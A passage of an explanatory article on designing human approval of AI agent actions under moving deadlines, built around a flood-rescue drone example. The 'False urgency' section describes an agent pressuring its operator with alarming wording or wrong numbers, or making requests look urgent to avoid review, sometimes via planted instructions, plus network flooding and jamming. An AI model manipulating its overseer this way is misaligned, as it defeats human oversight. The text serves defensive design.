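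Asking the approver to write a reason adds 1.2 to the average value when five minutes are available, but makes every answer 15 seconds late when only two are. When response times vary, asking for a reason is worthwhile if it makes fewer than about one in five of the otherwise timely answers late.

The delay also affects other requests. In the earlier queueing example, an operator with six drones spent 2 minutes on each decision, and the average response time was 4.8 minutes. If she spent another 30 seconds writing a reason for each decision, the average would rise to 7.0 minutes, because each request would also wait while she wrote reasons for the ones ahead of it. If she explained only one decision in ten, the average would rise by about 12 seconds.

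Mitchell and colleagues recommend reasoning probes only for high-stakes moments, which is consistent with this result. Anthropic says permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Writing reasons for 100 requests would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, and people would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

A probe about assumptions can reveal that a late approval is based on outdated information. If the drone's operator writes that she is approving the route because the gusts will not arrive until 14:09, software with the new forecast could alert her that this is wrong. But she might write about power lines instead, and her outdated belief about the wind would stay hidden.

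Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on reviews. People may have stopped paying attention if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if review times don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated. They warn that the measure can stop being useful once people are judged by it. An operator who knows her manager distrusts fast approvals has a reason to wait before approving, which could make her miss a short deadline.

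### A fixed wait and a moving deadline

The approval deadline determines whether the operator has time to write a reason. Developers set the length of the timeout in these products before the wait begins, so it does not represent that deadline.

Suppose a developer gives every request a five-minute timeout.

| Request | Real time available | If the person approves after 4 minutes | If the person approves after 20 minutes |
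|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the route after the wind changes | 2 minutes | The software accepts an approval that is 2 minutes late | The request has already timed out |
| Fly the route under the first forecast | 5 minutes | The approval is on time | The request has already timed out |
| Delete test data before tonight's backup | 6 hours | The approval is on time | The request has timed out, although the approval would still have been useful |

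No single timeout suits all three requests. A longer one would save the third but leave the first open even longer after its deadline, and a shorter one would do the reverse.

Developers can partly solve this by calculating a separate timeout for each request. Temporal's example allows this because the program can set the timeout when it sends the request. That works for the flood drone if the forecast is right. If the wind changes, the program keeps the old timeout and would still carry out the operator's late approval.

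The timeouts in the Temporal, Cloudflare and Airflow guides work this way, and Anthropic's toolkit leaves any timeout to the developer. None describes a built-in setting for a deadline tied to an outside event. *Faramesh*, the research design described earlier, comes closer because new information about the system's state can end a wait.

If an Airflow task fails during a review, it can run again and reuse the reviewer's earlier comments. If the new run produces a different output, for example because a tool returned new data, Airflow discards the comments that no longer apply and asks the reviewer again. But Airflow compares the outputs only when the task runs again, so a change in the weather during an uninterrupted wait would not trigger a comparison.

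Developers could build a moving deadline from features these products already have. Temporal's example waits until a decision arrives or the timer runs out. A developer could also make it stop waiting when a program that monitors the forecast sends a message that the plan has expired. With Cloudflare, the monitoring program could call the function that rejects a waiting request. With Anthropic's toolkit, the developer's program could stop waiting and return a refusal, with a message explaining that the plan expired and nobody rejected it.

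Each of these would need a reliable source for the outside event, and a developer would have to write and test the connection to it. A message at 14:02 could then stop the drone from acting on the flood operator's approval at 14:03:30, but she would still have spent those 90 seconds checking a route the drone could no longer fly. Temporal's example prints its request once, in a terminal window, and has no step that corrects the request when the deadline changes.

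## Designing the deadline, the alert and the timeout

To spare the operator that wasted check, her screen has to show the new deadline while she can still meet it. The system therefore has to keep working on a request for as long as it is open:

1. Calculate the approval deadline from current conditions.
2. Recalculate it whenever one of those conditions changes.
3. Compare the time available with the time the person is likely to need.
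4. Raise the alert, or send the request to somebody else, if time is running short.
5. Apply a default, chosen in advance, if nobody has answered by the deadline.
6. Check the plan again after approval and before carrying it out.

These steps come from several fields, including alarm design, aviation and computer security, so a designer would still have to test them together.

### Calculating the deadline

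Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, calculated a separate deadline for each request from an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic signal for right of way:

time budget = distance to the intersection / speed

A vehicle 100 meters away arrives in 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.3 seconds at 110 km/h. A roadside computer makes the decision, so the study does not show how people cope with so little time. These figures also slightly overstate the time available to decide, because the signal needs time to change and other traffic needs time to clear. The drone's formula avoids this by subtracting transmission and execution time.

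Before it grants a request, the roadside computer looks up the latest evidence that nobody has tampered with its own software. A monitoring program renews this evidence every two seconds, so it may already be two seconds old when a request arrives. Nikou and colleagues therefore calculate two margins:

response margin = time budget − time taken to decide

freshness margin = oldest evidence allowed − age of the evidence at the decision

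Under their rule, the computer may grant a request only if the evidence shows no tampering and neither margin is negative. If it refuses, it reports whether the reason was tampering, stale evidence or a late decision.

The researchers simulated the vehicle and the intersection but measured decision times on real hardware. In 50 trials without heavy network traffic, 95% of decisions took no more than 0.56 seconds. From this they calculated how far away a vehicle traveling at 110 km/h must be when it makes its request.

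| Age of the evidence when the vehicle asks | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 17 m |
| 1 second | 48 m |
| 2 seconds | 78 m |
| 10 seconds | 323 m |

Old evidence used up much more distance than the decision did. The researchers rejected any evidence older than the time budget, and a looser limit would give lower figures.

The flood drone's evidence is the weather forecast, so frequent downloads matter here too. The planner should also allow for a slow crossing and an early storm. If the gusts could arrive 30 seconds sooner than forecast, a deadline of 14:02:00 should become 14:01:30.

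Nikou and colleagues also found that such a system's log of refusals can hide late decisions. Evidence collected before a request is always at least as old as the time spent deciding, so if the age limit is no longer than the time budget, every late decision also relies on stale evidence. Their software checks freshness first, so it would label all of these refusals "stale", and a team reading the log would conclude that no decision was ever late. Recording each request's margin against both the age limit and the time budget avoids this.

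### Matching the alert to the time left

The system can compare the time available with how long similar decisions have taken. The average is a poor guide, as it is for takeover times in cars. If nine out of ten route checks take less than three and a half minutes, an ordinary alert is enough for a five-minute deadline. With 55 seconds left, even a loud alert won't give the operator time for a normal check.

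In *CRIOP*, a method for assessing control rooms, Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues (2025) discuss the airline crew who landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled their engines. The pilots took two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and colleagues consider an exceptional minimum for decisions under duress. This is a judgment based on one flight with experienced pilots and a well-designed cockpit, not a measured limit, but it suggests that a two-minute deadline is very short for an operator who also has to notice the request.

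Control rooms have long ranked alarms by severity and response time, which is how EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines priority in *Alarm Priority*. EEMUA's *Critical Alarm* reserves the highest level for cases where a serious plant incident will follow unless the operator acts immediately.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) gives more detailed guidance for offshore oil and gas installations:

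- Priority should depend on the harm that the operator can prevent and on the time available to prevent it.
- A plant should have no more than four levels of priority.
- About 80% of alarms should have the lowest priority, 15% the next, and 5% a high one.
- Operators should not be able to change priorities themselves.
- High-priority alarms should leave the operator enough time to act effectively.

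The last rule matters for expired requests. A request that the operator can still answer should rank above a route that nobody can approve in time, even if the route has the earliest deadline.

The directorate's guidance also limits how many alarms a person should receive. The directorate considers two to ten alarms a minute hard to cope with during a major disturbance, and warns that even fewer than one a minute may be difficult if several need a complex response. Six flood drones that all send a request within a minute would fall into the two-to-ten range, and each route needs a complex response. Better ranking would help the operator choose where to start, but she would still need more time or more people.

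A forecast that keeps changing could also make an alert switch on and off. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this in CODA, a prototype assistant for air traffic controllers. CODA takes more initiative when the controller's workload rises above one threshold and less when it falls below a lower one. In both cases, the workload must stay past the threshold for a minimum time before CODA responds.

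Deadline alerts could use the same method to lower their urgency, but they should not wait before raising it. If a new forecast moves the drone's deadline three minutes earlier, a 30-second wait to see whether the change lasts would use up much of the time left. The station could sound the alert immediately and lower it only after a later deadline has held for 30 seconds.

### Saying "standby"

An operator who has seen a request but cannot decide yet needs a way to say so. In the text messages that pilots and air traffic controllers exchange by data link, a pilot who needs more time can answer "standby". The controller then knows that the message arrived and that an answer will follow, but the pilot has not accepted the instruction, and the exchange stays open. Some of these systems also alert the controller if a response timer runs out.

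For approval requests, a "standby" button would help the station distinguish an operator who is thinking from one who has not noticed the request. The station could stop repeating the alert if she presses the button and send the request to a colleague if she does not. But pressing it must not change the approval deadline, because the gusts will arrive at the same time either way. The countdown should also stay on the screen, or she may believe she has gained time.

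A system that sends the request to a colleague has to do so early enough:

latest time to ask a colleague = approval deadline − colleague's likely response time

If the colleague needs three and a half minutes and the deadline is 14:05:00, the station should send the request by 14:01:30. Once the deadline moves to 14:02:00, the station would have to send the request by 13:58:30, before the request existed.

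### The states of a request

To apply these rules, the software has to record what has happened to each request. Seven states cover the main possibilities.

| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened | Nobody has opened the request | The operator opens it, the deadline passes, or the plan stops fitting |
| Under review | The operator has opened it but has not decided | She approves or declines it, the deadline passes, or the plan stops fitting |
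| Approved | She has agreed, and the software is checking the plan again | The drone starts, or the software withdraws the plan |
| Executing | The drone is carrying out the plan | It finishes, or stops if it safely can |
| Declined | A person refused the plan | The planner may propose another |
| Timed out | The deadline passed without a decision | The system applies the default |
| Withdrawn | The plan stopped fitting before the drone started | The planner may propose another |

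A new deadline triggers a new alert but does not change the state. A new route starts a new request because the operator has not reviewed that route. The last three states are separate so that neither the planner nor anyone reading the log later treats a timeout as a refusal.

With this procedure in place, the drone in the flood example downloads a forecast every minute. The rescue team has decided beforehand that if nobody answers in time, the drone may fly along the bank to a closer launch point, from which the crossing takes 50 seconds.

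| Time | What happens | State | Approval deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The drone sends route A | A unopened | 14:05:00 |
| 14:00:05 | Route A appears on the operator's screen | A unopened | 14:05:00 |
| 14:00:40 | She opens it | A under review | 14:05:00 |
| 14:01:00 | The drone downloads the forecast of gusts at 14:06 and recalculates the deadline | A under review | 14:02:00 |
| 14:01:05 | A tone sounds, and the screen shows "Route A: decide by 14:02:00, 55 seconds left" | A under review | 14:02:00 |
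| 14:01:30 | She understands the route but has no time to ask about power lines, so she presses "standby" | A under review | 14:02:00 |
| 14:02:00 | The station removes the "approve" button | A timed out | Passed |
| 14:02:10 | No approval has reached the drone, so it leaves for the closer launch point and sends route B | B unopened | 14:05:00 |
| 14:02:15 | Route B appears, and she opens it | B under review | 14:05:00 |
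| 14:02:40 | She understands route B and asks the boat crew about power lines | B under review | 14:05:00 |
| 14:04:40 | The crew has seen none, and she approves | B approved | 14:05:00 |
| 14:04:50 | The approval arrives, and the drone checks route B against the 14:04 forecast | B executing | Met |
| 14:05:40 | The drone lands, 20 seconds before the gusts | Finished | Met |

The deadline for route B, calculated as before, is 14:06:00 − 0:10 − 0:50 = 14:05:00. The operator needs 4 minutes and 40 seconds in all, over a minute more than in the original example, but her approval is now on time.

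The drone waits until 14:02:10 to apply the default because an approval sent at 14:01:59 would still be on its way at 14:02:00. If the drone left at 14:02:00, it could be flying along the bank when a valid approval for route A arrived.

This outcome depends on the closer launch point. Without it, an accurate deadline would only have shown the operator that she had to approve an unchecked route or let it expire.

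### What to do when time runs out

Moving to a closer launch point buys time, and it is one of six broad defaults.

| Default | What the drone does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Drops the route and stays where it is | The family gets no help, although the route may have been safe |
| Hold safely | Stays ready and looks for a calmer period | The battery runs down, or its waiting place stops being safe |
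| Buy time | Moves to a closer launch point | The move uses battery charge, and the operator may still not answer |
| Ask someone else | Sends the request to a second operator | The second operator has to start from the beginning |
| Act reversibly | Photographs the crossing from the bank and returns if told to | The action turns out to be harder to undo than expected |
| Act fully | Crosses the water | The drone flies a route that the operator would have rejected |

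Buying time and asking someone else only postpone the decision, so each needs another default to follow it. In the example, the drone could buy time once, then cancel if nobody had answered by 14:05:00.

The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong action does, how much of that harm people can undo, and what happens if the drone does nothing. In an invented example, 20% of proposed routes are faulty. Flying a faulty route does 100 units of harm if the drone is lost, or 10 if it can turn back. Failing to fly a sound route does 30 units of harm if no other help is near, or 2 if a boat will arrive in ten minutes.

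| | A mistake costs 100 | A mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No other help is near | Act 20, cancel 24 | Act 2, cancel 24 |
| A boat is on its way | Act 20, cancel 1.6 | Act 2, cancel 1.6 |

Each figure is the expected loss, so lower is better. For example, 20 is the 20% chance of a faulty route times a loss of 100, and 24 is the 80% chance of a sound route times a loss of 30.

When no other help is near, acting is clearly better if the drone can turn back. If it can't, acting is only slightly better, and a small error in the estimates could make canceling better. For example, if 25% of routes were faulty instead of 20%, the expected loss would be 25 from acting and 22.5 from canceling. When a boat is on its way, canceling is better whether or not the drone can turn back, but only slightly better if it can.

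The same drone may therefore need different defaults on the same day, depending on whether anybody else can reach the family.

### Acting when there is no time to ask

Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that some actions should go ahead without individual approval. The paper is about software security, where a system may need to slow a flood of login attempts within seconds. If a competent person needs more time for a review than is available, asking for approval cannot provide a real check. Designers can then either let the system act within limits or choose not to automate the action.

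Under Ghanem's proposal, an accountable person sets those limits in advance. The system can then act at once, while people can still stop it and later review a sample of its actions. He considers reversibility the most important criterion because a mistake that can be undone does limited harm. Blocking a network address for an hour is suitable because the block ends by itself. Cutting off a computer that a business depends on is suitable only if the organization has tested how to restore it automatically.

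Ghanem's text describes every action within the limits as reversible, but his table also allows an urgent action that is hard to undo if an independent check can verify it. Crossing the water would fail the rule in the text, but the table might allow it if separate software could check the drone's route against reliable maps of power lines. Ghanem says that physical systems need separate treatment because people often cannot undo what those systems do, so his framework does not settle the case.

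Veyrié and colleagues set a narrower limit for CODA. In its most active mode, the assistant takes over a task and gives the controller a short time to veto. It may do this only with tasks that are not critical to safety, have limited consequences, and remain visible and reversible. It could help with a speed change meant to smooth the flow of traffic, but not with the same change meant to keep two aircraft apart. By this standard, the flood drone could move along the bank without approval but would need approval to cross the water.

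CODA also becomes more cautious when it lacks reliable information about the controller's mental state, and asks for approval or leaves the task to the controller no matter how busy the traffic is. Veyrié and colleagues developed these rules with expert controllers but did not measure whether the rules improve performance.

The main objection to acting after a timeout is that silence is not consent. An operator may be silent because she has not seen the request, because the radio link has failed, or because she has found a problem and is still working out what it is. In the last case, the drone would act despite the problem she had found.

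Permission given in advance answers part of this objection. The system acts on an earlier decision by a named person, so it doesn't have to treat silence as a yes. The log should record "acted under standing permission, no answer received" and that person's name, instead of an approval. But the person who gave permission in the morning did not know about the afternoon's power line or the boat in the drone's path. Billings insisted that consent be informed, and general permission is necessarily less informed than approval of a particular route.

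Treating silence as permission also creates a bad incentive. A developer could make a system more autonomous just by shortening the veto period from five minutes to ten seconds, without anyone deciding that it should be. Ghanem's rules guard against this by requiring a person to approve every change to the limits.

The strength of each side's argument depends on the action. If the drone can return from the bank at any moment, acting on general permission does little harm, even when the operator would have objected. If it cannot return from the water, her silence gives it no information about what she was checking, and the only argument for crossing is the harm of leaving the family where they are.

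### Checking again after approval

The last step is to revalidate the action after a person approves it. *Faramesh* does this for every action, and its software refuses any action it lacks the information to decide on.

An action that passes receives a permit tied to that exact action, which includes the version of the rules and a digital fingerprint of the recorded situation. In the developer's own tests on a single computer, all 50,000 attempts to use a permit issued under outdated rules failed. The whole decision typically took about 2 milliseconds, so a check like this would use almost none of the drone's available time. Designers have to plan for it more carefully on a roadside computer with a time limit of 0.65 seconds.

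Such a fingerprint changes if any part of the recorded situation changes. If it covered the drone's exact battery level, a drop from 81% to 80% could cancel a good approval. Designers therefore have to decide which changes should cancel an approval.

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky gives the example of an employee who approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. He argues that her approval should cover only the order she saw, and that a material change to the supplier, destination, value or payment instructions should cancel it. He also argues that it should expire after a short fixed period, such as five minutes.

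For the drone, a material change would include a different landing spot, a different crossing, or gusts that arrive before it can land. A fixed five-minute limit would not replace the check for gusts, because in the flood example the plan can expire within five minutes of a valid approval.

When the second check fails, the system should notify the operator, or she may tell the boat crew that the drone is coming. The message should give the reason, for example "Route B withdrawn: gusts now due at 14:05", because knowing what was wrong with this route may help her approve another more quickly.

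### False urgency

The deadline strongly influences the operator, so setting it too late or too early can do harm. A deadline that is too late leads to the silent shift described earlier, while one that is too early creates *false urgency*, pressure to answer sooner than the situation requires. In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots missed more conflicts when they were short of time.

False urgency can be unintentional. In a dissertation on industrial alarms, Hills found that the share of alarms marked high priority averaged five to six times the limit in industry standards. He concluded that this put operators under stress to respond faster than a low-priority alarm would require.

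An AI agent could produce the same effect by adding "approve immediately or the family will drown" to its request. It might do this to complete its task, or because an attacker planted instructions in a document it read. Either way, the operator would be under pressure to skip the check that could reveal the problem.

The deadline should therefore come from data the agent cannot write. The weather service supplies the arrival time of the gusts, the aircraft's records supply its speed, and the control station measures the delay on the radio link. The agent supplies only the route. Even without urgent wording, the agent could create false urgency by supplying a wrong number. If it claimed the crossing took 4 minutes and 50 seconds instead of 3 minutes and 50 seconds, the original deadline would move from 14:05 to 14:04.

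*Faramesh* discards an agent's written justification before evaluating the action, so persuasive wording cannot influence the software's decision. But it does not specify the approval screen's design, and a person could still read the same text there. A safer screen would separate the agent's explanation from the deadline and show where the deadline came from, such as "Gusts at 14:06, weather service, updated 14:01".

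An attacker can still delay the decision when the system uses independent data. In the traffic signal study, the vehicle's distance and speed determine the time budget, and the researchers assume that an attacker cannot change them. But an attacker could flood the network with messages to make the decision late. When the researchers sent about 17,000 messages a second over the network, the average decision time rose from 0.42 to 0.54 seconds. They ran only seven trials under these conditions, so the size of the increase is uncertain, and they did not attempt a real attack.

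An attacker who jams the drone's radio link could delay the operator's approval until the timeout, when the default takes effect. This would stop the rescue if the default is to cancel, or remove the operator from the decision if the default is to cross, and no default prevents both.

A designer can avoid rewarding urgency. If any request with less than a minute left may go ahead without approval, an agent can avoid review by making its requests look urgent or sending them late. Permission to act alone should depend on the type of action and whether people can undo it, as Ghanem proposes. The station can then alert the operator more loudly when a deadline is short, without making a dangerous action easier to carry out.

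### Testing with a moving deadline

A test of these measures has to include deadlines that change. Tsipursky proposes a simulation in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes an important term. The organization measures whether employees notice, whether the system cancels the approval, whether the completed purchase matches the approved one, and whether staff can reconstruct what happened. The organization can run the same simulation with the deadline as the term that changes.

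| What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The deadline moves earlier before the operator opens the request | The request moves up the queue and shows the new deadline |
| The deadline moves earlier while she is reviewing the route | An alert identifies the route and gives the new deadline |
| The new deadline has already passed | The system closes the request and applies the default |
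| The gusts move earlier after approval but before takeoff | The second check stops the drone, and the operator learns why |
| The radio link loses the update | The screen warns that it can no longer confirm the deadline |
| She approves one second before the deadline | The drone waits for the approval to arrive before applying the default |
| The agent writes "20 seconds left" when five minutes remain | The screen still shows five minutes |

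Testers should run the whole chain together. When a plant relies on an alarm to prevent a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts the sensor, the alarm, the person's response and the equipment that carries out the action as parts of one safety function.

A few successful runs are weak evidence. A system that failed to report 5% of deadline shifts would still pass 50 tests in a row about 8% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 59 successful tests, and ruling out rarer failures would take more. The team can automate large numbers of software tests, but should save tests that involve operators for questions about what people notice and decide, because those tests can't be run automatically at that scale.

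For each request, in tests and in normal use, the system should record:

- the deadline on the screen and the real deadline, each time either one changed
- when the operator received, opened and answered the request, and when she pressed "standby"
- the age of the forecast behind the decision
- the response margin and the freshness margin, even if the first one checked was already negative
- whether the request ended in approval, refusal, timeout or withdrawal, and which default followed
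- the result of the second check, and what the drone then did

The team can use these records to compare typical review times with the time available, which Ghanem recommends along with tracking the length of the queue. If reviews usually take longer than the deadlines allow, the organization should stop counting that approval step as a check. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate treats both very short and very long response times as warnings, since they suggest that people are not using the system as intended.

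As in the alert experiment proposed earlier, some test routes should contain planted faults and others should keep their original deadline. In normal use, the team should also follow up a sample of requests that timed out. If a boat usually reached the family anyway, canceling did little harm. If nobody reached them, the team may need a second operator or a different default.
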